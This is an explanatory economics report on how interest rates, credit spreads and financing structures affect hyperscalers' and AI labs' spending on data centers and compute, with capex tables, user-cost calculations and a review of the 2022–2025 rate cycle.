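# How credit conditions and the cost of capital affect the pace of frontier AI

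## Who pays for frontier AI, and where credit comes in

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Labs train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. They call this processing power compute and measure it in operations or chip-hours. They use it to train models, to run smaller experiments that teach them how to train better, and to answer users' requests once a model is on sale. Successive generations of models have used far more compute than earlier ones, and buying it now takes more cash than most of the companies involved generate.

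*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a single data center campus for training AI costs $8.2 billion if it draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, the substations and grid connection for roughly $0.4 billion, and the chips, servers and networking for $5.6 billion. About two-thirds of the money therefore goes into equipment with a short life. The big cloud companies assume this equipment lasts five to six years, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026), but some investors think three or four is more accurate.

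Labs rent much of their compute from hyperscalers, the few internet and cloud companies with the most data center capacity: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Newer, smaller firms called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, also rent out AI chips. They usually borrow heavily to buy those chips.

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash its ordinary business brings in, minus capex. When free cash flow is negative, the company must cover the shortfall by borrowing, raising money from shareholders or drawing down its savings.

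### Four sources of money

Until about 2024, the hyperscalers paid for nearly all of their data centers out of operating cash, which is what remains of their revenue from advertising, software and cloud services after running costs. This money is the easiest to spend because no outsider has to approve it. Labs inside a hyperscaler, above all Google DeepMind, also draw on it. Microsoft still relies on it more than its rivals do. According to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), Microsoft was the only one of the five hyperscalers that had issued no bonds in 2026 by late November, though FactSet notes that it also uses finance leases, which are effectively borrowing, more than the others do.

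A company can also sell new shares. Shareholders are promised no payments, which suits a business that is losing money, but they expect a higher return than lenders do because they take more risk. Independent labs have relied on this money to grow. Some of their largest shareholders are also their cloud providers. Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Hyperscalers had long not needed to sell shares, but in June 2026 Alphabet priced a sale of $84.75 billion, which FactSet describes as the largest ever by a listed company. However, $40 billion of that is mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, so the total somewhat overstates the new money for AI.

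A company can also borrow by selling bonds, taking bank loans, or going to private credit funds, which lend outside the public markets. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, so it is roughly the interest rate the company would pay to borrow more. The credit spread is the difference between that yield and the yield on a government bond with the same time to maturity. It shows how much extra return lenders want for the risk of not being repaid. Traders quote it in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

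Rating agencies grade borrowers by that risk. The upper grades are "investment grade", and borrowers below them issue "high-yield" bonds at wider spreads. Four of the five hyperscalers are comfortably investment grade, while S&P has given Oracle the lowest investment-grade rating since July 2026. Neoclouds, and the developers who build data centers for others to rent, depend most on debt. AI infrastructure made up 5% of high-yield bond issuance in 2025 and 20% in 2026 up to early November, according to a fund manager cited in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (徐, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

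A company's cost of capital is the average return its lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much money each group supplies.

Suppliers and landlords provide the fourth kind of funding, often without handing over any cash. A landlord can build a data center with borrowed money and let the tenant pay for it in rent. By FactSet's count in mid-2026, the five hyperscalers had about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that did not yet appear as liabilities on their balance sheets. Meta, for example, sold 80% of its Hyperion campus project to the private credit firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion at 6.58%. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed directly for at least one percentage point less. The difference adds up to more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt, and in return Meta keeps the borrowing off its books.

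A supplier can also offer a backstop, a promise to cover some of the lenders' losses if the borrower or tenant stops paying. 徐 describes a data center at a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio that a SoftBank subsidiary is paying for and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia supplies the chips and backstops the lease. Independent labs need this kind of support. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, and he writes that labs that get their capacity through hyperscalers are "effectively renting" the hyperscalers' "balance sheet strength and creditworthiness."

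### Spending, cash flow and debt

Hyperscalers spent $97 billion on capex in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The same series shows $777 billion for 2026 and a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Other counts differ, partly because analysts include different companies and partly because some include leases. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion for 2026, with a trillion likely in 2027. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers those four plus Oracle and SpaceX.

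The table shows the plans in Fitzgerald's tally alongside Brill's bond figures, which exclude what the companies raised through joint ventures and other separate entities.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Bonds issued in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | $63 billion, plus about $36 billion in foreign currencies |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $45 billion, plus about $35 billion in foreign currencies |
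| Microsoft | about $170 billion | none |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $25 billion |
| Oracle | outside Fitzgerald's tally | $25 billion |

The hyperscalers' capex is now close to 100% of their operating cash flow, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

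Borrowing has filled a growing part of the gap. New debt equaled 9% of the five hyperscalers' capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026, by FactSet's calculation, and their total debt reached about $700 billion. They sold an average of $28 billion of US bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and $121 billion in 2025. The six companies S&P follows raised more than $400 billion in debt and shares in the first eight months of 2026, and 徐 reports that nearly all of it went into AI infrastructure.

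Forecasts of how much more they will need have risen quickly. In late summer, S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found the AI build-out more extreme in scale than the internet bubble of the late 1990s, but without the kind of financing that had made that boom fragile. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported S&P's December update in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Analysts now expect the five hyperscalers' capex to exceed their operating cash flow over fiscal 2026 to 2028. Their forecast for the group's net debt (debt minus cash) in fiscal 2028 doubled between August and November, from $141 billion to $285 billion.

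Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, is calmer about the debt. He notes that the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) has risen by $323 billion. A little over one year of the additional earnings would therefore equal all of the additional debt, which is light borrowing by the standards of most industries. FactSet similarly puts total debt at around one year's EBITDA or less for every hyperscaler except Oracle.

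The comparison's weakness is that EBITDA ignores the cost of replacing chips, which is becoming one of these companies' largest costs. A company can have a low ratio of debt to EBITDA and still spend more cash than it takes in each quarter. In Brill's own forecast, the hyperscalers' free cash flow bottoms out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turns positive by 2029. S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow at all six of its companies in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

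Both forecasts assume that capex growth slows around 2028, but analysts have repeatedly underestimated capex. Between August and December 2026, they raised their estimate of the five companies' spending for 2026 to 2030 from $5.3 trillion to $5.8 trillion.

The forecasts also assume that customers pay. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of future revenue, and two loss-making labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for 40% of it, according to 金融界. Investors who buy a hyperscaler's bonds therefore rely indirectly on those labs' ability to keep raising or earning money.

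### Interest rates in late 2026

This borrowing has grown while credit has become more expensive. On September 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its benchmark rate by a quarter of a percentage point to 3.75–4%, its first increase since 2023 (CBS News, *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023*). It held the rate there in October. Its next decision is due on December 9, and ABC News called another increase "nearly certain" in *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026).

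The Fed's rate governs very short loans. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds, which investors set by trading, is a more useful benchmark for a company that wants to borrow for ten years. Once (2026) reported in *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* that the yield reached 5% in September and was back above that level on December 1. It had already hit its highest level since 2007 by early November. But credit spreads, the extra yield companies pay over Treasuries, have stayed narrow. Brill puts the average for investment-grade companies in the high 70s in basis points. Adding the two, a typical investment-grade company pays a little under 6% to borrow for ten years, and most of that is the government's own borrowing cost.

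AI may itself be pushing up the benchmark ten-year yield, though nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of other causes. Fed Chair Kevin Warsh attributed the yield's rise to a stronger economy, the war with Iran, and hyperscalers "out in the market raising funding". Roytburg reported that the bond manager PIMCO thinks AI's role is overstated and attributes the rise mostly to the war and to investors' new view of how willing Warsh is to raise rates.

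### From credit to capability

In theory, credit conditions affect the pace of frontier AI because the price and supply of money determine how many chips and buildings companies can order. Those determine how much compute labs have for training and experiments, which determines how capable the next models are. Tighter credit would affect each of these steps in order, with a delay at each one. For example, the Hyperion data center project raised its debt in October 2025, but Meta's leases there don't begin until 2029.

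Any of the links may be weaker than it looks. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned capex for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity, not for financial reasons. Economists call a shortage that sets the pace like this the binding constraint, and easing any other shortage has no effect. If power or chips are the binding constraint, somewhat more expensive credit may not slow frontier AI down.

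Dollars are also an imperfect measure of compute. Part of the jump in 2026 capex reflects higher memory chip prices, according to FactSet, and some of the compute companies buy is used to serve customers instead of training new models. Models also improve through algorithmic progress, as researchers keep finding methods that achieve the same capability with less compute.

Credit can tighten because lenders charge more or because they lend less. Suppose lenders put up 80% of the cost of the $8.2 billion campus, leaving the developer to find $1.64 billion. (Van Nieuwerburgh gives 70 to 80% as common for the buildings and power equipment; this example applies 80% to the chips too, for simplicity.) If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, the developer pays about $66 million more a year, which is under 1% of the cost of the campus. A developer who expects high returns will probably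 still build. But if the rate stays the same and lenders cover only 60%, the same $1.64 billion is enough for only half the campus. In the extreme case, which economists call credit rationing, lenders refuse to lend more at any interest rate, so the developer can't borrow more even by offering a higher rate.

Warsh rejects the argument that AI investors expect returns so high that interest rates don't matter to them. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he said in October (Estrada, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors*). He also pointed to wider spreads on some assets as a sign that investors were becoming choosier. Brill describes changes that affect how much borrowers can borrow more than the interest they pay. Lenders increasingly want faster repayment, stronger leases, more collateral, and finished projects instead of construction sites. A developer with a half-built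 data center and no highly rated tenant could meet none of these demands even if the average investment-grade spread didn't change.

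## How interest rates change the cost of computing power

A rise in interest rates raises the cost of owning chips by a smaller percentage than the cost of owning the buildings that house them, because chips lose value so quickly that interest is a fairly small part of their cost. Economists make this comparison using an asset's user cost, the cost of owning it for one year. Dale Jorgenson made the concept central to the theory of investment in the 1960s.

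### The yearly cost of owning an asset

Suppose a company borrows the price of a chip, p, at interest rate r, uses the chip for a year and then sells it. At the end of the year it owes p × (1 + r). The chip has aged, which takes a fraction d off its value (depreciation). New chips of the same kind have also become cheaper, which takes off a further fraction f. The company can therefore sell the chip for p × (1 − d) × (1 − f), and its cost for the year is the difference:

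p × (1 + r) − p × (1 − d) × (1 − f) ≈ p × (r + d + f)

User cost is approximately the price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate, depreciation and the expected fall in price. This leaves out d × f, which is small. In theory, a company that pays with its own cash has the same user cost, because it gives up the return it could have earned on the money elsewhere.

If a chip loses 20% of its value a year from aging and falling prices together, owning it for a year costs 26% of its price when the interest rate is 6% and 30% when the rate is 10%, an increase of 15%. Owning a building that loses 5% of its value a year costs 11% of its price annually at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one, an increase of 36%.

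Companies usually keep an asset for its whole life, so it is more practical to spread the cost evenly over that life, as a bank does with a mortgage. The equal yearly payment on a loan of P over n years at annual interest rate r is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Discounted at rate r, the n payments add up to P. Interest rates matter slightly less here than in the user-cost formula because the borrower repays part of the debt each year and pays interest only on the rest.

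### A one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a newer estimate of up to $47 billion for sites that use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, from the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers. That estimate includes 3,557 server racks at $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion, and about $15 billion for everything else. The split is almost the same as Epoch AI's.

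The table applies the loan formula to Epoch AI's figures. It assumes the hardware lasts five years, everything else lasts twenty, and neither is worth anything afterwards.

| | Price | Yearly cost at 6% | Yearly cost at 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $30 billion | $7.1 billion | $7.9 billion | 11% |
| Land, buildings, cooling and power | $14 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | 35% |
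| Whole site | $44 billion | $8.3 billion | $9.6 billion | 15% |

On the same yearly budget, a company could afford about an eighth less compute at a 10% interest rate than at 6%. If compute purchases are growing 2.5-fold a year, this shortfall equals less than two months of growth. As long as the budget keeps growing as before, the company reaches each later level of compute about two months late.

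Four percentage points is a large increase. A one-point increase, from 6% to 7%, adds 3.5% to the yearly cost, equivalent to about two weeks of growth. The Fed's quarter-point rise in September 2026 would add less than 1%, even if companies' long-term borrowing costs rose by the full quarter point.

The example leaves out electricity, which Foxconn puts at $1.3 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site. Including it reduces the effect of the four-point rise from 15% to 13%, because the power bill doesn't depend on interest rates. The example also leaves out interest during construction, which would increase the effect. The sites Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. If the $14 billion were outstanding for an average of one year before the site opened, four extra points of interest would add $560 million, or a little over 1%, to the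 total cost of building it.

Disagreement about how soon chips become obsolete changes the estimated cost of compute more than any likely move by the Fed. If the hardware lasts three years instead of five, the yearly cost at 6% rises from $8.3 billion to $12.4 billion. Epoch AI's more detailed model of a one-gigawatt hyperscaler site, which includes running costs, estimates about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

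### Thin margins and borrowed money

A 15% rise in costs can take away most of a company's profit. Suppose the owner of the one-gigawatt site earns $10 billion a year from renting it out, after paying for electricity and other running costs. At 6% interest the owner keeps about $1.7 billion of that, and at 10% about $0.4 billion, so profit falls by almost three-quarters. If the site brought in $15 billion instead, the same rise in rates would reduce profit by less than a fifth.

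Borrowing magnifies the effect. Consider a project that earns 12% a year on its total cost, with lenders supplying 80% of the money and shareholders 20%. If the debt costs 6%, interest takes 4.8 points of the 12, and the remaining 7.2 points give shareholders a 36% return on their share of the money. If the debt costs 10%, their return falls to 20%. That may still look attractive, but it leaves a much smaller margin if the project earns less than expected. If it earns 8%, shareholders still make 16% with debt at 6%, but nothing with debt at 10%.

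董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, which summarizes a report by the technology publication The Information on data center lending in autumn 2026, gives the example of a project that needs a 12% return and can no longer be justified once its borrowing costs come close to that. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data center for Meta, sold bonds at a slight discount with an interest rate of 7.875%. If 12% is the right threshold, a developer borrowing on similar terms still has a few percentage points to spare.

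Neoclouds are more exposed to interest rates than hyperscalers because they borrow a larger share of what they spend and have no large older business to absorb a loss. Arkady Volozh, chief executive of the neocloud Nebius, said in an interview that banks would lend to his company at 10 or 12%, but that such a rate "kills all of the economy". He said the difference between paying 6% and 10% is "like 20% of extra margins" on a five-year contract. In *What Nebius CEO Just Said Shows How Quickly the Fed Can Kill*, Duprey takes this to mean that such an increase would erase about 20% of margin over a contract.

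Volozh's 20% appears to be four percentage points multiplied by five years, which gives the extra interest as a share of the amount borrowed if Nebius repays nothing until the end. If it repaid in equal installments, the extra interest would be about 13% of the loan. The share of revenue depends on how much rent the equipment earns. For the site that brings in $10 billion a year, the extra interest would be about 12% of revenue if the owner had borrowed the whole cost. This is still a serious loss for a company like Nebius, which aims for an adjusted EBITDA margin of around 40%, because that margin has to cover interest and replacing chips.

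So far Nebius has mostly avoided such rates. In March 2026 it priced $4.3 billion of convertible notes at 1.25% and 2.625%. Lenders accept such low interest because they can exchange the notes for shares if the share price rises enough. Customers also paid Nebius $3.2 billion in advance in the first quarter, more than its $2.5 billion of capex. Nebius relies on large customers such as Microsoft and Meta. Volozh has described using these customers' money and credit standing to help Nebius expand, according to New Project Media's *Nebius to pursue full-stack AI cloud expansion leveraging hyperscale data center contracts*. A fall in its share price or the loss of a large customer would probably hurt a company that raises money this way more than another quarter-point rate increase by the Fed.

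The price of credit risk also varies between companies by far more than the Fed is likely to move rates. Credit default swaps insure lenders against a borrower's default. In late July 2026, five-year swaps cost more than 7% of the insured amount per year for CoreWeave, more than 2% for Oracle, and between 0.5% and 0.85% for the largest hyperscalers, according to State Street's *Impact of rising financing costs on the AI CapEx cycle*. State Street warns that prices for the riskier companies may overstate the risk of default, since some shareholders may be buying the swaps as a cheap hedge against a fall in the shares.

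State Street also points out that companies increasingly sell bonds that last ten or twenty years, although the chips they buy can be obsolete in three to five. A long bond at a fixed rate protects the borrower if rates rise later and keeps yearly payments low, but the company still owes money on the chips after they are obsolete. If it borrowed $30 billion for chips at 6% and repaid it in equal installments over twenty years, it would still owe about $25 billion after five years, when the chips needed replacing. With an ordinary bond, which the borrower repays in full at the end, it would still owe the entire $30 billion.

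### How companies respond to interest rates

Higher interest rates raise the user cost of compute, but companies may not buy less of it as a result. In the standard theory, a company approves every project that it expects to earn more than its cost of capital, so some projects drop out when that cost rises. Economists have had trouble finding a strong effect of this kind in practice, partly because rates often rise when the economy is strong, which is also when companies want to invest.

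In *Do CFOs Think Investment is Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (2013), Federal Reserve economists Sharpe and Suarez used a September 2012 survey of 517 finance chiefs at US companies outside the financial sector. The finance chiefs said how far borrowing costs would have to move to change their investment plans, assuming demand stayed the same. Sixty-eight percent said no fall in rates would lead them to invest more. They were somewhat more sensitive to increases. Sixteen percent would delay or stop projects if rates rose by one percentage point or less, but 58% would need a rise of more than three points or would not change their plans at all.

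Of the companies that planned to borrow, 19% would respond to a rise in interest rates of one percentage point or less, compared with 12% of companies that had no such plans. Among companies that expected revenue to grow by more than 5%, only 6% would respond to a rise that small. Companies that would ignore a fall in rates most often said that they had plenty of cash or would not use debt to pay for an additional project.

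Hyperscalers used to fit both descriptions of a company insensitive to interest rates. They still expect fast growth but now borrow heavily, so the survey suggests they have become more sensitive, though it doesn't show by how much. The survey is a limited guide to AI because a third of the respondents had less than $25 million in revenue, interest rates were unusually low in 2012, and the questions were hypothetical. Sharpe and Suarez add that total investment could still fall a lot if the minority of companies that react to higher rates make very large cuts. This matters for AI because a handful of companies do most of the spending.

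The survey also helps explain why companies respond so little to interest rates. Most set a hurdle rate, the minimum return a new project must promise before managers approve it. Sharpe and Suarez compared surveys going back to 1985 and found that the typical hurdle rate stayed near 15% while the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell from about 10% to 2%. A project that promises at least 15% will usually still look worthwhile if the cost of borrowing rises from 6% to 7%. In a later version, *Why isn't Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates* (2014), they found that companies expecting more growth tended to have higher hurdle rates.

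These surveys compared different groups of companies at different times, whereas Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, followed the same companies over the years. They and their assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from companies' calls with investors between 2002 and 2021, and recorded the hurdle rates and costs of capital that managers mentioned. Their data cover about 2,500 large companies in 20 countries.

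Managers noticed changes in interest rates and updated their estimates of the cost of capital, but they rarely changed their hurdle rates. Over periods of less than two years, changes in a company's estimated cost of capital had no measurable link to changes in its hurdle rate. Over three to four years, a one-point rise in the cost of capital went with a 0.25-point rise in the hurdle rate. The two moved almost one for one only over periods of more than ten years. Gormsen and Huber calculate that this makes investment about a tenth as sensitive to the cost of capital as in the standard model.

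Hurdle rates affect how much companies invest. When the gap between a company's hurdle rate and its cost of capital widened by one percentage point, its investment over the next year was lower by 0.8% of its capital. Many managers defended stable hurdle rates on the calls, arguing that stable rates kept executives from spending shareholders' money just to make the company bigger.

If AI companies behave like the companies in this sample, their hurdle rates will barely reflect the September 2026 interest rate increase by late 2028. By then, much of the hardware they bought before the increase will be near the end of its useful life.

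Inflation can also increase investment. In *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), a summary of their research, Gormsen and Huber report that companies whose hurdle rates change most slowly invest more when they expect higher inflation. A fixed hurdle rate of 12% requires a real return of about 10% when inflation is 2%, but only about 8% when inflation is 4%, so more projects qualify. When the Fed raises rates because inflation has risen, as it did in 2026, this effect may offset some of the restraint on investment.

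Neoclouds probably respond more than this research implies. Gormsen and Huber find larger gaps between hurdle rates and the cost of capital at companies that face little competition, which can more easily absorb higher borrowing costs. Neoclouds have less room to do so because they rent out similar chips in competition with one another and with the hyperscalers. Managers can also leave a hurdle rate unchanged, but they can't ignore an interest payment that exceeds their rental income or a lender who refuses to provide the money.

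### The disagreement between Slok and Warsh

"AI spending is not sensitive to higher interest rates," writes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, in *Fed Fighting FOMO* (2026), whose title refers to hyperscalers' fear of missing out. As evidence, he noted in May that analysts kept raising their forecasts of 2027 capital spending even though interest rates had risen in the preceding months. In August, in *Why Higher Rates Are Slowing the Economy Less Than in Past Cycles* (2026), he explained that companies expect returns well above the higher cost of capital and feel they need the capacity for strategic reasons, whatever it costs. He also noted that data center construction continued to surge after the Fed began raising rates in 2022, while office construction fell.

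This evidence is weaker than it looks. Strong demand for AI could raise both capex forecasts and interest rates, especially if AI borrowing is pushing yields up. The forecasts also can't show how much companies would have spent if rates had stayed lower. In the one-gigawatt example, an extra percentage point means a fixed budget buys about 3% less compute. Nobody could detect an effect that small in a year when hyperscalers' capex was on course to rise by more than 80%. Slok's figures do rule out an effect large enough to outweigh everything else, which is enough to support his main point that rate increases had not slowed the boom.

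On October 28, 2026, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh responded to this line of argument, though not to Slok by name, saying that interest rates "get in the cracks". He added, "I don't believe that they're somehow divorced from the rest of the economy," as Estrada reported. He cited wider credit spreads as evidence, but the Fed's rate increase may not have caused them. Spreads could also widen because companies are selling so many AI bonds, or because investors doubt that particular projects will pay off. Warsh acknowledged at the same press conference that high-tech investment was still leading the acceleration in business investment, but the Fed had raised rates only six weeks earlier, so this doesn't refute him.

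The way companies pay for AI may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates*, published on Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn argues that AI spending seemed immune to interest rates because companies paid for it from their own cash flow. Companies tend to treat that money as cheap, and market rates affect it less. Now that investment exceeds cash flow, the additional money comes from bond investors, who charge market rates and, for some companies, a noticeable premium for risk. If so, Slok could be right about past spending and Warsh about future spending. This explanation fits Sharpe and Suarez's finding that companies with plans to borrow are more sensitive to rates, though even among those, most said rates would have to rise by two percentage points or more before they changed their plans.

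Another explanation is that the two men mean different things by interest rates. Slok is writing mainly about the Fed's rate and its direct effect on borrowers. In Apollo's *AI Boom*, he argued that rising share prices at the largest technology companies ultimately pay for data centers, and that capex therefore depends on broader financial conditions as well as the Fed's rate. By July 2026, he had also written in *The Market Is Asking Questions* (2026) that investors had begun to ask whether AI revenue would cover the cost of capital before the equipment lost its value. Warsh claimed that interest rates affect almost everything "directly, or indirectly". Share prices are the most obvious indirect route. Higher yields on safe bonds make shares less attractive, particularly in companies whose profits are mostly years away.

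Many Fed officials have signaled support for further rate increases (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*), but each quarter-point would add at most about 1% to the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site. The larger risk, which Warsh described in November, is that after so much investment "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall." If higher rates helped cause such a fall, labs and neoclouds that depend on selling shares or convertible notes could lose far more compute than the loan formula implies.

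## AI spending while interest rates rose, 2022 to 2025

Between March 2022 and July 2023 the Fed raised its benchmark rate from almost zero to 5.25–5.50%, and AI spending rose sharply before the rate had come down much. The period resembles a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control change one condition and researchers observe the result. But it is flawed because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, partway through the rate increases, so demand for AI changed at almost the same time.

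The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* lists eleven rate increases in sixteen months, four of them by three-quarters of a percentage point. The Fed then held the rate steady for more than a year. It cut the rate by one point between September and December 2024, and by another three-quarters of a point between September and December 2025, to 3.50–3.75%. That was far above its level in 2020 and 2021.

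### Capital spending, company by company

The table sets the Fed's rate beside yearly capex from company accounts, in billions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's rate at year-end | 4.25–4.50% | 5.25–5.50% | 4.25–4.50% | 3.50–3.75% |
| Amazon | 58.3 | 48.1 | 77.7 | 128.3 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| Microsoft (years to June) | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 64.6 |

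The companies define capex differently. Amazon subtracts proceeds from property sales and incentives, and Meta adds principal payments on finance leases. Alphabet counts only cash purchases, and its last two figures come from Beancount's *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026). Oracle's capex started from a much smaller base and grew fastest, by 431% between 2022 and 2025, according to Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*. By 2025 it equaled 58% of the company's revenue.

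In 2023, the year rates peaked, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta was 11% lower than in 2022. The drop could reflect higher rates, but it isn't clear evidence of their effect, because Amazon's total includes warehouses, and it was building fewer of them after expanding rapidly during the pandemic. The AI boom shows up in the three companies' yearly totals only from 2024.

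The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the five hyperscalers' quarterly capex, including new finance leases, and found growth of 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Compare the Cloud's totals, which begin with 2022, rise from $158 billion to $411 billion in three years, or about 38% a year. The lower figure includes the pause before the boom, which Epoch AI's leaves out. Epoch AI notes that the companies don't disclose how much of their capex goes to AI.

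### Venture funding, share prices and Meta's retreat

Outside funding became scarce for technology companies. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell by about a third in 2022. Worldwide venture funding in 2023 was less than half its 2021 peak. Venture funds profit by selling startups to the stock market or to larger companies, so a fall in share prices lowers what they can expect to earn from a startup. By 2023, the funds' own investors could also earn about 5% on short-term government debt without the risk of backing startups.

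Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. That year it raised its capex by 66% while its revenue fell by 1% and its operating profit by 38% (Meta, 2023). It announced 11,000 layoffs in November. When it published its annual results in February 2023, it also lowered its capex plan for 2023 from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, canceled several data center projects and wrote off $1.3 billion of data center assets. It ended up spending about $28 billion in 2023.

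Meta was not short of money. It held $40.7 billion in cash and securities, and it had spent $27.9 billion buying back its own shares in 2022. It had also borrowed despite higher rates, taking on its first long-term debt, $9.9 billion, after the Fed began raising them. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Meta announced plans to buy back another $40 billion of shares on the same day it confirmed the data center cancellations.

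Shareholder pressure explains the retreat better than the cost of debt does. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so other shareholders couldn't force him to cut spending. But Meta pays its staff partly in shares, $12 billion worth in 2022, and a low share price makes those payments more expensive for existing shareholders. The shares jumped when Zuckerberg promised restraint, and Fortune (2023) attributed the jump more to the promise than to the better-than-expected results that came with it.

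Higher interest rates were only one reason the shares had fallen. Advertising was weak, Apple's privacy changes had made Meta's ads less effective, and Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, lost $13.7 billion in 2022. The cuts also did not target AI in particular. Meta said it was moving to a cheaper data center design that could handle both AI and other work, and its capex grew by 40% in 2024 and 84% in 2025. Reality Labs lost more in each of those years than in 2022.

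### Why the largest companies could keep spending

In January 2023, with the Fed's rate already above 4%, Microsoft announced a multiyear investment in OpenAI, which the press reported as $10 billion. It had announced 10,000 layoffs five days earlier. In the fiscal year that ended that June, Microsoft's operations brought in $87.6 billion in cash, about three times its capital expenditure. It issued no new debt and spent $22.2 billion on buybacks, more than twice the reported size of the OpenAI investment. Microsoft did not need to borrow to make the investment.

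Alphabet had even more room to raise its capex without borrowing. In 2023 it generated $101.7 billion of operating cash and spent $32.3 billion on capex and $61.5 billion on share buybacks (Alphabet, 2024). It could have almost tripled its capex by canceling the buybacks. American companies in general had unusually large cash reserves. S&P Global calculates that companies in the S&P 500 held cash equal to 3.3 times their yearly capex in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom.

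A rate increase can raise the income of a company with more cash than debt. Alphabet earned $1.1 billion in interest in the last quarter of 2023, up from $659 million a year earlier, while its interest expense fell from $90 million to $69 million. That expense works out to roughly 2% a year on its long-term debt, because Alphabet had borrowed at low fixed rates before 2022 and still had years to repay. Amazon had more debt but paid only $1.9 billion in interest on it in 2024, according to a copy of its annual report on CapEdge, and its capex that year was about forty times as large.

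By late 2023, Alphabet could have earned about 4% a year on the cash it was spending, up from a little over 2% in late 2022. In principle, that raised the return a data center had to offer, but managers rarely change their hurdle rates when interest rates move. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting in AI was a much greater risk than overinvesting. A couple of percentage points of lost interest hardly matter to an executive who holds that view.

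US business investment as a whole also rose throughout 2022 and 2023 even as the Fed raised rates, as Chinn points out on Econbrowser.

### Whether AI was immune to interest rates

Companies increased AI spending while interest rates were high, but they might have increased it more if rates had been low. The release of ChatGPT led executives and investors to believe that AI could earn far more than they had thought, and nobody can observe how much companies would have spent in 2023 with ChatGPT but without the rate increases.

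Higher interest rates could have caused a fairly large loss of compute without it being visible. Suppose companies' borrowing costs had risen by the full 5.25 percentage points, from 6% to 11.25%. By a standard user-cost calculation, the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center would rise by about a fifth, so a fixed budget would buy about a sixth less compute. If budgets were growing by 72% a year, companies would make up the difference in about four months, a delay that could not be detected from spending figures alone. The real effect on hyperscalers was probably much smaller, because long-term rates rose less than the Fed's rate and these companies borrowed little.

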